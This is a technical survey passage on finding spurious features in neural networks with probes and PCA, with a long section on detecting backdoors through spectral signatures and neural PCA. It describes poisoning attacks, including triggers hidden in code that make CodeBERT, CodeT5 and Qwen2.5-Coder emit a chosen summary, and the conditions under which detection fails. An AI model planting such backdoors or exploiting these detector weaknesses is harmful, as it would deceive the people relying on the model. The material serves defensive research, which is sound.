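A network might also encode the core feature in its middle layers and lose it before the last one. Hameed, Nanfack and Belilovsky (2024), in *Not Only the Last-Layer Features for Spurious Correlations*, therefore trained the new classifier on features selected from every layer. Compared with using only the last layer, this raised worst-group accuracy from 86.0% to 88.6% on CelebA and from 67.3% to 69.7% on a set of skin-lesion images, but lowered it from 92.8% to 90.9% on Waterbirds. The skin-lesion gain is about as large as the variation between runs, and most of the selected features came from late layers, so these networks seem to lose little information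 about the core feature before the last layer.

Texture is a clearer case of a preference that retraining the last layer can't undo. A network trained on ImageNet classified pictures by shape 21.4% of the time when their shape and texture indicated different objects. When Kirichenko and colleagues retrained its last layer on images with the original texture removed, this rose to 34.0%. Training a whole network on such images gives 81.4%.

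### Where the shortcut sits

A probe combines all the units in a layer, so its accuracy doesn't show whether a few units carry the shortcut or many do. To find out, Le, Schlötterer and Seifert, the team that clustered the Colored MNIST activations, introduced a *neuron spurious score* in *An XAI-based Analysis of Shortcut Learning in Neural Networks* (2025). For each image, they compute a heatmap of how much each region affects one neuron in the penultimate layer and keep only the strongest part. The score is the share of this part that lies inside the spurious feature, averaged over 50 images. A neuron that responds only to the coloured patch in a skin-lesion photograph would score 1.

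In a ResNet18 trained on skin lesions, neurons' scores ranged from 0 to 0.8. High-scoring neurons consistently responded to the patch and low-scoring ones to the lesion, while those in between responded to the patch in some images and the lesion in others. In a vision transformer, the average score was 0.23, compared with 0.40 in the ResNet18, and no clear set of patch neurons stood out. Some of the transformer's attention heads, which pass information between image regions, used information from the patch while processing the lesion.

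Switching off the ResNet18 neurons that scored above 0.7 raised worst-group accuracy only from 37% to 40%. Retraining the last layer raised it to 71% and set 80% of the weights to zero, but the average score only fell from 0.40 to 0.39. Le and colleagues conclude that retraining changes how neurons combine but doesn't remove the spurious feature.

Retraining only the classifier leaves the representation frozen by design, so the network still encodes the patch, but the new classifier may ignore it. If one neuron responds to the lesion plus the patch and another to the patch alone, the classifier can subtract the second from the first to leave only the lesion, so it needs the patch neuron to cancel the patch. The score also depends on the size of the cue. A neuron that responded equally to the whole picture would score 0.1 for a patch covering a tenth of it and 0.8 for a background covering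 four fifths, so scores from different datasets are hard to compare.

Experiments on sound recordings suggest that a shortcut can affect every layer. *SpurAudio* (Abu Ayoub, Tukan and Mualem, 2026) mixed sounds such as coughing with unrelated backgrounds such as church bells. The classifiers had to recognise new kinds of sound from one or five labelled examples each. Accuracy fell when the background differed between these examples and the test clips, and in two convolutional networks the drop was already present in the activations of the first block. This doesn't show that the first block had learned a shortcut, because it receives both sounds mixed together and even a block with random weights would probably pass both on.

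The background mostly changed the length of the representation vector, not its direction. In one small network, the average length was 83 for clean sounds and 59 for mixed ones. Abu Ayoub and colleagues found the same contraction with all 15 training methods they tested on that network, though in a deeper network the background also affected direction. If a background shortens every vector without changing its direction, no single direction represents the background, and a linear probe or PCA may find it only in part. However, they compared clean sounds with mixed ones, so their results don't show how the network distinguishes between backgrounds.

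### When a probe reads a feature the network doesn't use

The main danger in this work is still mistaking a successful probe for evidence of a shortcut. Walker, Humayun and colleagues (2026) demonstrate this danger with FashionMNIST in *The Linear Centroids Hypothesis*. They coloured its clothing images with ten colours and varied the correlation between colour and clothing type from none to complete. At each of six correlation levels, they trained five convolutional networks to classify the clothing, then trained linear probes to predict the colour from the activations.

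The probes could decode colour even when the colours were random and therefore useless for the task. Standard training doesn't reward a network for discarding unneeded information.

Walker and colleagues propose probing a different vector, the *centroid*, which describes how the rest of the network responds to the activations. If the later layers compute the class scores f₁, …, f₁₀ from the activations h, the centroid is the sum of the scores' gradients,

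μ(h) = ∇f₁(h) + … + ∇f₁₀(h).

Each entry of a centroid gives the rate at which the sum of the scores changes with one activation. Probes on the centroids read colour poorly when it was random and better as it became more useful for the task. Walker and colleagues claim that their method filters out spurious features, but they call a feature spurious when the network does not use it. The method should therefore keep a colour shortcut that the network uses, as a detector needs it to.

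The formula does not always reflect a hidden unit's effect on the prediction. If a unit responds to colour by raising one class score and lowering another by the same amount, its contributions cancel in the sum, although it can change the prediction. A unit that raises all ten scores equally changes the centroid but not the prediction. At the penultimate layer, where only a linear output layer follows, the gradients are the same for every image, so a centroid probe would detect nothing even in a network that used only colour. This problem did not affect the FashionMNIST networks because the researchers took the activations one layer earlier.

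The experiment also used correlation strength as a stand-in for reliance on colour. That is reasonable on average, but networks trained on the same data can differ in how much they use a cue. A more direct test would recolour the test images, record each network's flip rate, and check whether the centroid probe's accuracy rises with it.

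## Finding a planted feature with principal component analysis, step by step

Principal component analysis (PCA), unlike a linear probe, can search for a planted feature without the cue labels. The procedure has six steps.

1. Choose a layer and record its activations.
2. Choose the inputs, which can be the training images, a set balanced by group, or the images of one class.
3. Subtract the mean activation and decide whether to rescale the units.
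4. Compute the principal components and decide how many to examine.
5. Work out what each component represents. Look at the images with the most extreme scores (positions along the component), and measure how well the scores separate the planted attribute.
6. Repeat the analysis on an untrained network and on one trained with the cue randomised.

The penultimate layer is a natural place to start because the output layer computes the class scores directly from it. The cue may be clearer in earlier layers, but each layer needs its own PCA because its units differ. The choice of inputs has larger effects than the choice of layer, and a small model can show them exactly.

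### A model with two features

Suppose that a layer's activation for an image is

h = y·a·u + s·b·v + noise,

where the label y and the cue s are each +1 or −1, u and v are perpendicular directions of length one, and the noise has variance σ² in every direction. The numbers a and b set how strongly the layer encodes the core feature and the cue. Holstege, Wouters and colleagues (2026), in *Whitening Improves Robustness to Spurious Correlations in Linear Probes*, use nearly the same model, with some extra variation in each feature.

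Let a = 1 and b = 2, with two classes of equal size and 95% agreement, which gives a correlation of 0.9. Without the noise, the variance is 1 along u and 4 along v, and the covariance is 0.9 × 1 × 2 = 1.8. The eigenvalues solve λ² − 5λ + 0.76 = 0, so they are about 4.84 and 0.16. The first component is about 0.42u + 0.91v and explains 97% of the variance.

This component mixes the two features. Label and cue mostly change together, so the direction with the most variance lies between u and v. If the cue is the stronger feature, the angle θ between the first component and v satisfies

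tan 2θ = 2ρab / (b² − a²),

where ρ is the correlation. Here θ is 25°. The table shows the scores of the four groups.

| Label y | Cue s | Share of images | First component | Second component |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| +1 | +1 | 47.5% | 2.24 | 0.06 |
| +1 | −1 | 2.5% | −1.39 | 1.75 |
| −1 | +1 | 2.5% | 1.39 | −1.75 |
| −1 | −1 | 47.5% | −2.24 | −0.06 |

The sign of the first score matches the cue in every group, so this component reveals the cue. But it would be hard to tell from the training images alone whether the component represents the cue or the label, because its scores have a correlation of 0.996 with the cue and 0.93 with the label. When the same component is used to score balanced images, the correlations are 0.97 with the cue and 0.23 with the label. The second component has its extreme scores on the images where the cue and label conflict.

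### One class at a time

Within one class the label is constant, so the core feature adds the same vector to every activation, and subtracting the class mean removes it. The cue still varies, with variance 4 × (1 − 0.81) = 0.76 along v. Without noise, per-class PCA therefore finds only v. This would be true even if the network encoded the cue more weakly than the core feature, whereas the first component of pooled PCA would in that case be closer to u than to v.

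The disadvantage is that the cue's variance within a class is much smaller than its total variance of 4. After centring, 95% of the images in the class y = +1 have a score of 0.2. The other 5%, the exceptions, have a score of −3.8 and account for 95% of the variance within the class. In the waterbird class of the Waterbirds dataset, the 56 pictures with a land background would largely determine the component. If those pictures also shared another property, such as a pose, that property would become part of the direction too.

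Real classes also vary in ways that this model leaves out. Waterbirds include albatrosses and mallards, so the core feature varies within the class, and differences between species could account for more variance than the background. The next section covers neural PCA and spectral signatures, two methods built on per-class analysis.

### When PCA cannot separate the features

With 100% agreement between the cue and the label, every training activation is y(u + 2v) plus noise. The two features always vary together, so all their variance lies along u + 2v, and the cue has no variance within a class. No analysis of these activations alone could recover u and v separately.

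Someone who planted the cue can still run the network on images they generate so that the cue is independent of the label, even if the training set contained no such images. On these balanced images, the covariance is zero, and PCA gives v with variance 4 and u with variance 1.

This works only because a and b differ. If they were equal, every direction in the plane of u and v would have the same variance, and PCA could not single out u and v. Even a tiny accidental correlation between cue and label would then turn the components by 45°, so that each mixed u and v equally. With a = 1 and b = 2, an accidental correlation of 0.05 turns them by only about 2°.

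Balancing the images requires knowing the cue. Balancing is a good way to test whether PCA can represent a planted feature, but someone searching for an unknown shortcut has to use the training images or images like them.

### Centring and scaling

Without centring, the first component may point towards the average activation. Pooled PCA subtracts the mean activation of all the images, and per-class PCA subtracts the mean activation of the class.

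Standardising, which divides each unit by its standard deviation, is a common further step, but it can hide a cue. If one unit carries the core feature and another carries the cue, standardising gives both a variance of 1 in the pooled example, so the first component becomes an equal mixture of the two. In per-class PCA, it removes the cue unit's extra variance, so that unit no longer stands out from units that contain only noise. If many units carry the cue, they still vary together after standardising, so some of the signal remains. Leaving the units unscaled is the safer default unless a few units have very large variances for unrelated reasons.

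Whitening gives every direction the same variance, so PCA can no longer rank them, but it can still help when training a classifier. Holstege and colleagues trained linear classifiers on the last-layer activations of networks fine-tuned on Waterbirds. Whitening the activations raised worst-group accuracy by 13.5 percentage points compared with no preprocessing, and by 23.6 points compared with standardising. Without preprocessing, the classifier relied on directions with large variance, but after whitening it relied on directions with much less. This suggests that the background contributes to the leading components of Waterbirds activations, though the experiment did not identify any single component as the background.

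The same paper gives a reason not to call a component spurious based on its variance alone. On the MNLI sentence pairs, whitening again moved the classifier towards directions with less variance, but worst-group accuracy did not change significantly. Holstege and colleagues suggest that the cue, a negation word, may not be a simple feature and may be needed to judge some of the pairs.

The length of the activation vectors can also dominate the first component. *Falsehood and Impossibility Are Different Directions in an AI's Representation of Language* (2026) describes a check for this in a language model. The study applied PCA to centred but unstandardised activations at four layers. At one layer, the researcher measured the correlation between the first component and vector length, then repeated PCA with every vector scaled to length one. This scaling would be a mistake for the sound classifiers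 in the previous section, because the background mostly changed the length of their vectors, so it is better to run PCA both ways.

### The detection threshold

With limited data, noise alone produces components that look important. Johnstone's *High Dimensional Statistical Inference and Random Matrices* gives an example with ten observations of ten independent variables, each with variance 1. The true eigenvalues are all 1, but the eigenvalues of a typical sample ranged from 0.003 to 3.07. The first component would explain 41% of the variance in that sample, even though the variables have no underlying structure.

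A real feature therefore has to exceed a threshold. Suppose that one direction has extra variance λ on top of noise with variance σ² in all d dimensions. This extra variance is called a *spike*. With n examples, PCA can detect it only if

λ > σ²·√(d/n).

Below the threshold, the largest eigenvalue is about σ²(1 + √(d/n))², the same as for pure noise, and the component is nearly perpendicular to the true direction. These results become exact as n and d grow in a fixed ratio.

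*Eigenvalues of Large Sample Covariance Matrices of Spiked Population Models* (Baik and Silverstein, 2004) proves the result for the eigenvalues, including for real-valued, non-Gaussian data and for samples with fewer examples than dimensions. *Phase transition of the largest eigenvalue for non-null complex sample covariance matrices* (Baik, Ben Arous and Péché, 2008) analyzes complex-valued Gaussian data with at least as many examples as dimensions in more detail. Baik and Silverstein's broader theorem is the relevant one here because activations are real numbers and Waterbirds has fewer waterbirds than the penultimate layer has units.

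PCA also overestimates the variance of the spikes it does detect. Baik and Silverstein simulated 1,000 examples in 2,000 dimensions. The noise had variance 1, and two directions had total variances of 3 and 4. The two largest sample eigenvalues were 5.85 and 6.40, close to the predicted 6 and 6.67.

### Applying the threshold to Waterbirds

The penultimate layer of a ResNet50 has 2,048 units. The training set has 1,113 waterbirds and 3,682 landbirds. The table applies the two-feature model to each class, with σ² = 0.8 in the last four rows.

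| | Waterbirds | Landbirds |
|---|---|---|
| Threshold in terms of σ² | 1.36σ² | 0.75σ² |
| Threshold | 1.09 | 0.60 |
| Variance of the cue within the class | 0.76 | 0.76 |
| Largest eigenvalue from noise alone | 4.44 | 2.44 |
| Largest eigenvalue with the cue | 4.44 | 2.47 |

The cue is detectable among the landbirds but not among the waterbirds, although the network encodes it equally strongly in both. The same result would hold for any noise variance between about 0.56 and 1.02. The waterbirds have the larger top eigenvalue, but it reflects only noise, so comparing raw eigenvalues between classes would point to the wrong class.

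Even among the landbirds, the top eigenvalue is only about 1.4% above the edge of the noise, and the component is a poor estimate of the cue direction. Johnstone gives a formula for the accuracy of the estimate,

(1 − γ/λ²) / (1 + γ/λ),

where γ = d/n and λ is measured in units of σ². He prints it as the cosine of the angle between the estimated and true directions, but it is the square of the cosine. For the landbirds it is 0.24, which means an angle of about 60°.

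More data would help, but the amount needed depends heavily on the agreement rate. With σ² = 0.8, a class needs about 2,300 images at 95% agreement before the cue passes the threshold. At 99% agreement it needs about 52,000, because the variance of the cue within a class falls to 0.16. About 80 images are enough if they are balanced, because the cue then has its full variance of 4. A stronger planted correlation therefore makes the cue harder to detect with per-class PCA, unless the network also encodes the cue more strongly.

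Pooling the classes has the opposite problem. With 4,795 images in two equal classes, the detection threshold would be 0.52. The first pooled component has a variance of 4.84 and is easy to detect, but the second has a variance of 0.16 and would be indistinguishable from noise. PCA would then find the component that mixes label and cue but miss the one that picks out the exceptions.

Even when a signal is far above the threshold, the component that PCA finds contains some noise. Johnstone and Lu (2009), in *Sparse Principal Components Analysis*, simulated 1,024 examples, nearly the size of the waterbird class, in 2,048 dimensions. Their signal had 100 times the variance of the noise, but the component was visibly noisy. They also proved that, in their model, the estimated direction converges to the true one only if d/n goes to zero.

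Their remedy is to keep only the coordinates with the largest variance before running PCA. In the simulation, this step and another that removed small entries reduced the average squared error about thirteenfold. The method depends on the signal being concentrated in a few coordinates, so it might suit the ResNet18 for skin lesions, which has distinct patch neurons, better than the vision transformer.

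Real activations do not have equal noise in every direction, so these thresholds are only a guide. Holstege and colleagues found that the eigenvalues of the activations on Waterbirds were very unequal. Variation in species, pose or lighting can create large components, so a cue can pass the threshold and still rank below those components.

### How many components to examine

Researchers often keep enough components to explain a chosen share of the variance, such as 90%. Johnstone's ten-variable example shows why this is a poor test of whether a component is real. If the noise were uniform, researchers could use the formula for the noise's largest eigenvalue to set a cutoff and examine only the components with eigenvalues above it.

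For real activations, a researcher can estimate a cutoff by randomly shuffling each unit's values among the images, separately for every unit. This preserves each unit's variance but breaks the relationships between units. Components with larger eigenvalues than any in the shuffled data reflect units that vary together, though not necessarily because of the cue.

Another check is to run PCA on two random halves of the data and see whether the same direction appears in both. Each half has fewer images, so weak cues are harder to find. Half of the landbirds would be 1,841 images, for which the detection threshold at σ² = 0.8 is 0.84. The cue has a variance of 0.76, so it would fail the check even though PCA on the full class can detect it.

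Examining more components also makes an accidental match more likely. If none of twenty components represented the cue, testing each at the 5% level would still produce about one apparent match on average. To correct for this, the researcher can shuffle the cue labels many times, record the best match among all twenty components each time, and compare the best match for the real labels with those from the shuffled labels.

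### Naming a component

A person can look at the images with the highest and lowest scores and describe what distinguishes them. Both ends need checking because the sign of a component is arbitrary. In per-class PCA, one end may show nothing unusual. In the two-feature model without noise, for example, the ordinary images all score 0.2, while the exceptions score −3.8. For waterbirds, one end should probably show birds on land and the other typical pictures.

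It is better to have someone who does not know the cue write the description, because a person who knows that the background was planted will probably notice backgrounds. The next step is to measure how well the scores separate the two values of the cue. A convenient measure is the probability that a random image with one value scores higher than a random image with the other. It is 50% for an uninformative component and 100% or 0% for perfect separation.

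This measurement should use images held out from the PCA. The images should also be balanced, or compared within one class. Label and cue agree in 95% of the two-feature model's training images, so a component that represented only the label would otherwise seem to separate the cue.

A component can separate two groups well even if its direction is inaccurate. The landbird component in the Waterbirds calculation is 60° away from the true cue direction. If the noise is Gaussian, its scores would still put a random pair of new landbirds, one on water and one on land, in the right order 94% of the time, compared with 99.9% for the true direction. The component would be good enough to suggest the background as a cue, but removing the component from the activations would leave most of the cue in place.

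### Two control networks

A component that separates red digits from green ones may not result from the planted correlation. Colour is prominent in the pixels, and Hermann and Lampinen found that linear classifiers can decode it even from untrained networks. The first control, as with a probe, is therefore to run the same images through the network with its initial weights, whether random or pretrained. A later section covers PCA on the changes in activations that fine-tuning produces.

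An untrained control is also useful because convincing pictures can mislead. Walker and colleagues note that in earlier research, gradient-based heatmaps, which mark the pixels that affect an output, looked essentially the same for trained and untrained networks. Images at the ends of a principal component could mislead in the same way.

The other control is a network trained the same way on data in which the cue is random. It shows what the network learns to encode when the cue does not help it predict the label. Park, Jung and colleagues (2022) made this comparison on a version of Colored MNIST in *Self-supervised debiasing using low rank regularization*. They examined the singular values of the penultimate-layer activations, which for centred data are proportional to the square roots of the PCA eigenvalues. They divided each network's singular values by the largest value for that network.

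The first few singular values were similar in the two networks, or larger in the one trained with the planted correlation, but the remaining values fell much faster in that network. Park and colleagues also measured the *effective rank*, which is high when many directions have similar singular values and low when a few dominate. The effective rank fell as the planted correlation became stronger. These results show that the correlation changed the representation as a whole, but a researcher would still have to name the components to identify colour as the cause.

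Both networks in such a comparison must process the same images. Suppose they encode the cue equally strongly, with b = 2, but the researcher runs per-class PCA on each network's own training data. The cue would have a variance of 0.76 in the network trained with the correlation and 4 in the control, because a random cue varies more within a class. The control would seem to encode the cue more strongly, even though only the images differ. Using one balanced set of images for both networks avoids this.

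Networks can also differ in the overall size of their activations, so it is better to compare the cue's share of total variance than its raw variance. Training several networks of each kind shows how much this share varies by chance. Some colour variation in the control is normal, since Walker and colleagues could still read colour from networks trained with random colours. If the cue component is consistently larger in the networks trained with the correlation than in both kinds of control, that is evidence that the planted correlation affected the encoding.

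## Two detectors that analyse each class separately

Spectral signatures and neural PCA run PCA on one class at a time, so that differences between classes cannot hide a cue. Spectral signatures uses each class's first principal component to choose which training examples to delete. Neural PCA splits a class score into components so that a person can look for spurious ones.

### Backdoors as planted correlations

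*Spectral Signatures in Backdoor Attacks* (Tran, Li and Mądry, 2018) presents a defence against backdoors, which are hidden rules that an attacker plants in a network through its training data. The attacker adds a small mark to some images and gives them the label of a chosen target class, for example by putting a grey pixel on pictures of planes and labelling them "bird". The trained network classifies ordinary pictures correctly but classifies a plane with the grey pixel as a bird.

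The mark is a spurious feature with a planted correlation, but it is much rarer in its class than the backgrounds in Waterbirds. Most waterbirds appear on a water background, so the exceptions are the images without it, whereas the exceptions in the bird class of a backdoored dataset are the images with the mark. Those images also show planes instead of birds, which may be part of why they stand out.

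### The spectral signatures algorithm

1. Train a network on the suspect data.
2. For each class, record the representation h of every training image and subtract the class mean m.
3. Find the top singular vector v of the centred data, which is the first principal component of the class.
4. Give each image the score ((h − m)·v)². Squaring makes the arbitrary sign of v irrelevant.
5. Delete the images with the highest scores. The number to delete is 1.5 times an assumed upper limit on the number of marked images.
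6. Retrain the network from new random weights.

The defender does not know the target class, so the algorithm deletes images from every class. With ten classes and a limit of 250 marked images, it deletes 3,750.

Tran and colleagues prove that the method works if the marked images are far enough from the others. Suppose that a share ε of a class is marked, that the mean representations of the marked and ordinary images are a distance Δ apart, and that neither group has a variance above σ² in any direction. The gap between the groups adds a variance of ε(1 − ε)Δ² along the line joining their means. If ε is below one half and

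Δ² ≥ 6σ²/ε,

then some threshold on the distance from the class mean along v separates the groups. Less than a share ε of the ordinary images lie beyond the threshold, and less than a share ε of the marked images fall short of it. With 5% of the class marked, the means have to be about 11σ apart, and with 1% about 24σ. For a finite training set, the constant rises from 6 to 10, and the number of images needed grows with the number of dimensions.

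The method can also work when this condition, which requires a Δ² of 66σ², fails. The statistics that Tran and colleagues report for two attacks with 500 marked images imply that Δ² was about 32σ² for cars labelled "cat" and 16σ² for planes labelled "bird". Yet in their main experiments, no attack of this size had more than seven marked images left after the deletion step.

### Results on CIFAR-10

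Tran and colleagues built eight attacks on CIFAR-10, which has 5,000 training images in each of its ten classes. Each attack had its own pair of classes and its own mark, which was a single pixel, an X or an L. For each attack, they added 250 or 500 marked images to the target class. They took the representations from a late layer of a ResNet.

Before the deletion step, the networks put between 74.2% and 99.9% of the marked test images in the target class. In all 16 runs, deletion and retraining brought this rate to within one percentage point of the rate for a network trained on clean data. Nine runs had no marked images left in the training data. The worst run had 57 of 250 left, but the rate still fell from 74.2% to 2.0%. The network had also learned this attack least well, and a cue that a network uses less may well leave a weaker trace in its activations.

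Adding marked cars to the cat class left a clear trace in the singular values. The first rose from 1,017 to 1,884, but the second only from 892 to 1,031. The same method failed on the raw pixels, so training evidently amplified the signal.

Tran and colleagues also tested whether variation within a class could hide the marked images. They merged cats and dogs into a class called "pets" and added marked cars to it. The method removed every marked car in all eight runs. Cats and dogs look fairly similar, though, so marked images could be harder to detect in a more varied class.

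Later results were less favourable. *Rethinking Backdoor Attacks* (Khaddaj, Leclerc, Mądry and colleagues, 2023) tested spectral signatures on eight other CIFAR-10 attacks. In four of them, the attacker changed the labels of the marked images. After deletion and retraining, accuracy on marked test images was 31%, 14%, 78% and 13%, compared with about 85% on ordinary ones, so three of these backdoors still worked well. In the other four, the marked images kept their correct labels, and accuracy on marked test images reached 72% to 86%. The method can therefore work even when the marked training images are correctly labelled, but its success varies greatly between attacks.

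### When marked images are no longer rare

*Fusing Spectral Signatures and Activation Clustering for Backdoor Detection* (Tamang, 2026) tested the method on CIFAR-10 with a white square as the mark. The table shows the AUC, the probability that a random marked image ranks above a random unmarked one. The last column gives the AUC that a perfect ranking within each class would achieve. This AUC is below 1 because Tamang ranked the images within their classes and then compared ranks across classes, so the top images of clean classes also ranked highly.

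| Marked share of training set | Marked share of target class | Measured AUC | AUC of a perfect ranking |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 9% | 0.93 | 0.96 |
| 5% | 33% | 0.81 | 0.85 |
| 10% | 50% | 0.55 | 0.78 |

The decline from 0.93 to 0.81 is therefore mostly a result of the scoring. The drop to 0.55 is a real failure, because the backdoor still worked on 97.2% of marked test images. Tamang doesn't explain this drop, but the squared score is probably the cause. If a share p of the class is marked and the means of the marked and ordinary images are Δ apart, the class mean is pΔ from the ordinary mean and (1 − p)Δ from the marked mean. The typical score of a marked image is then about 100 times that of an ordinary image when 9% of the class is marked, four times when a third is marked, and the same when half is marked. The first component may still separate the two groups perfectly, with one on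 each side of the class mean, but squaring removes the sign that distinguishes them.

On a set of chest X-rays, where at most 28% of the target class was marked, the AUC was always at least 0.99.

### How many vectors to use

One singular vector may not capture every trigger. *Spectral signatures* for program code often score each example on several, usually the top ten. *Detecting Stealthy Data Poisoning Attacks in AI Code Generators* (2025) explains that representations of code are more diverse, so the signal may not lie along one direction.

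Le, Le-Cong and colleagues (2025), in *Optimizing Spectral Signature in Code Backdoor Detection*, tested this choice on CodeBERT and CodeT5, two older language models for code. The task was to summarise Python functions. The attacker hid a trigger, such as a line that does nothing, in some functions and gave them all the same summary, which stated that the function loads safely from disk. The researchers tried 28 settings of the detector against nine attacks. The table shows how often the trigger still worked after deletion and retraining.

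| Marked examples | 1 to 3 vectors | 10 to 50 vectors |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 97.8% | 10.8% |
| 5% | 75.9% | 82.2% |
| 10% | 90.1% | 91.7% |

When 1% of the examples were marked, using more vectors made a very large difference. The researchers recommend fewer vectors at higher rates, but the differences at those rates are smaller than the uncertainty they report. On the newer Qwen2.5-Coder, also at 1%, going from 10 to 50 vectors halved the success of two kinds of trigger but had no effect on a third.

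No setting was best against every attack. In one case, the usual setting left the trigger working 100% of the time, while the best one reduced this to 4.3%. But a defender could not have chosen the best setting in advance, because the researchers identified it by measuring the attack's success. The share of marked examples deleted was a poor guide to whether the trigger still worked, with a rank correlation of 0.31. The share of clean examples among those left was a better guide, at 0.76, but calculating it requires knowing which examples are marked.

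### From backdoors to natural features

Khaddaj and colleagues argue that, without assumptions about the data or the attack, nobody can distinguish a backdoor trigger from a natural feature. They pasted hats onto some cats in ImageNet, and the trained network became more likely to answer "cat" for any picture with a hat. Tennis balls work as a trigger in ImageNet even though nobody planted them. When a dataset contains such natural triggers, deleting unusual images automatically is risky because some of those images may be useful. Someone has to identify the feature and decide whether it belongs to the class.

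### Splitting a class score into components

Neuhaus, Augustin and colleagues (2022), in *Spurious Features Everywhere*, developed neural PCA for this purpose. It starts from the penultimate-layer activations φ(x) of an image x. For class k, it multiplies each activation by the weight that connects that unit to the class score:

ψ(x) = w ⊙ φ(x),

where w holds the output weights of class k and ⊙ means multiplying entry by entry. The entries of ψ(x) add up to the class score, apart from a constant b. A unit with no influence on the score has a weight of zero and so cannot affect the components, however much it varies.

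The next step is ordinary per-class PCA on these weighted activations. If ψ̄ is their class mean and vₗ the direction of component l, the contribution of that component to the class score is

αₗ(x) = (sum of the entries of vₗ) × (vₗ · (ψ(x) − ψ̄)),

and the whole score is

f(x) = α₁(x) + α₂(x) + … + (sum of the entries of ψ̄) + b.

For example, suppose a layer has two units, with weighted activations of (6, 2) for one image and (4, 2) on average for the class. The image's score is then 2 above the class average. If the components point along (1, 1) and (1, −1), the first contributes 2 and the second contributes 0. Moving along (1, −1) raises one unit's contribution by as much as it lowers the other's, so the second component never affects this class score, even if the activations vary a lot along it. The arbitrary sign of a component no longer matters either, because reversing vₗ changes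 the sign of both factors in αₗ.

### Making the components visible

To show what a component responds to, Neuhaus and colleagues start with a plain grey image and adjust its pixels in 200 small steps to make αₗ as large as possible, within a limit on the total change. With an ordinary network, the result looks like noise, because tiny pixel changes can greatly change the activations. They therefore use an *adversarially robust* network, one trained to give stable answers when someone deliberately makes small changes to the pixels. Its visualisations contain recognisable objects.

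If the visualisation for "hummingbird" shows a bird feeder but no bird, and the network still gives the image a high probability of being a hummingbird, the feeder alone may be enough for that answer. Neuhaus and colleagues call such a feature *harmful*. It matters that the visualisation starts from a grey image, because a photograph of a hummingbird would already contain the bird.

### Searching all of ImageNet

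The robust network was a ResNet50, so each of the 1,000 ImageNet classes had 2,048 components. For each class, Neuhaus and colleagues visualised the 128 components with the most variance, then kept the ten whose visualisations the network assigned to that class with the highest confidence.

For each of these ten components, a machine-learning researcher looked at the visualisation, the five training images with the highest αₗ, and heatmaps of the image regions that contributed to αₗ. The researcher marked a component as spurious if the visualisation mainly showed something that was not part of the class object, the five images consistently contained it, and the heatmaps mostly highlighted areas outside the class object. This took about 45 seconds per class, or 13 hours in total, and produced 337 spurious components. A second person checked these and rejected 15, leaving 322 in 233 classes.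 (The conference version of *Spurious Features Everywhere* gives 230 classes.) The second person reviewed only the marked components, so this check could not find spurious features that the researcher had missed.

For hummingbirds, the second component represented the feeder. A feeder was clearly visible in 15% of the training images and partly visible in another 15%. Hummingbird feeders appeared in no other class, so the feeder resembled a backdoor trigger in that it was absent from most images of its class but perfectly predicted the class where it appeared. An earlier method by Singla and Feizi, which inspects the five most important single units for each class, missed the feeder. Neuhaus and colleagues compared the two methods on the same network and found that the single units often shared the same top images, while the components' top images were more varied.

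### Testing with the spurious object alone

To check their findings, Neuhaus and colleagues looked for real photographs that contained the spurious feature but not the class object. Four networks, three of them not adversarially trained, classified pictures of feeders without hummingbirds as "hummingbird". They did so even when bees were sitting on the feeder, although "bee" is also an ImageNet class.

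The researchers built a test set, Spurious ImageNet, with 75 such photographs for each of 100 features. They sorted the nine million pictures in another collection, OpenImages, by αₗ and took candidates from the top. They kept a picture only if two people agreed that the feature was present and the class object absent, and at least two of the four networks predicted the wrong class. The test set therefore shows that these errors happen, but not how often they happen in random pictures of bird feeders.

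For each class, the AUC on this test set is the probability that a network gives a higher class probability to a real example than to a picture with only the spurious feature. The robust network averaged 0.630. A vision transformer scored 0.850 when trained only on the usual 1,000 classes and 0.917 when first trained on a larger version of ImageNet. That version has separate classes for some of the spurious objects, such as bird feeders, which may help a network tell them apart from the class object.

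A network with a high AUC can still make many errors. For the class "quill", a feather pen, one network had an AUC of 0.93 but classified more than 70% of pictures showing only handwriting as quills. The AUC was high because the network usually gave pictures of real quills an even higher probability. *SpurLens* later used the same 100 classes to look for spurious cues in language models that accept images.

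### SpuFix

Because neural PCA writes the class score as a sum, Neuhaus and colleagues could correct it without retraining. Their method, SpuFix, subtracts the positive contributions of the components marked as spurious:

corrected score = f(x) − Σ max(αₗ(x), 0).

It does not change negative contributions because they may have a different meaning. On Spurious ImageNet, the robust network's average AUC rose from 0.630 to 0.763, while its accuracy on ordinary test images fell from 57.4% to 56.8%. For "bookshop", where the spurious feature was a shop front, the AUC rose from 0.332 to 0.932.

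This test favours SpuFix, since the researchers selected the pictures for their high αₗ and SpuFix subtracts that quantity. They therefore collected another 30 pictures without using any network, ten each of bird feeders, canal-side buildings and US flags. The original network assigned 21 to the associated classes (hummingbird, gondola and flagpole), and the corrected network assigned seven. The sample is small, but this improvement does not depend on how they chose the main test set.

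To apply SpuFix to another network, they found the direction in its weighted activations that varied most closely with αₗ over the training images of the class. The gains were usually much smaller. The vision transformer trained on 1,000 classes rose from 0.850 to 0.859 without losing accuracy. Either the matched directions only partly capture the features or the other networks rely on them less.

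### Choosing between the two methods

Spectral signatures suits cases where a few examples in a class are bad and the rest are sound. The defender has to choose a layer and guess how many examples are bad, but doesn't have to look at any images. The method deletes the same number of images whether or not the dataset is clean, so the deletions don't show whether there was anything to find. It can miss marked examples if ordinary ones vary more in another direction. *Towards a Defense Against Federated Backdoor Attacks Under Continuous Training* (2022) constructs a case where this happens and the deletion step increases the share of marked examples.

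On Waterbirds, spectral signatures could make the shortcut worse. In the two-feature model from the previous section, the exceptions have a score of −3.8 along the first component of their class and the other images have 0.2. The squared scores are 14.4 and 0.04, so the method would delete the waterbirds on land first. With those gone, every remaining waterbird would have a water background. A researcher could instead use the same scores to find the exceptions and give them more weight in training.

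Neural PCA would keep the counterexamples, but the person judging a component could miss the cue because they see the five images with the highest αₗ. When nearly every image in the class contains the cue, those five look typical, and the images that would reveal it have the lowest αₗ. The visualisation might still show the cue. For "puck", the method found ice-hockey players, even though they dominate the class and the puck is often too small to see.

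Neural PCA also relies on a person's judgement of what belongs to a class. That judgement is easier to make about a bird feeder than about a texture or a shade of colour. The method can overlook a feature outside the top 128 components, or one that another network uses but the robust network does not. The photographs without the class object show that many of the features it found are real, but not how many it missed, because nobody planted the features in ImageNet.

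## When the leading components miss or misrepresent a feature

Spectral signatures and neural PCA both start from the directions in which activations vary most. They can therefore miss a feature that accounts for little of the variance, even if the network depends on it completely.

### An easy feature and a hard one

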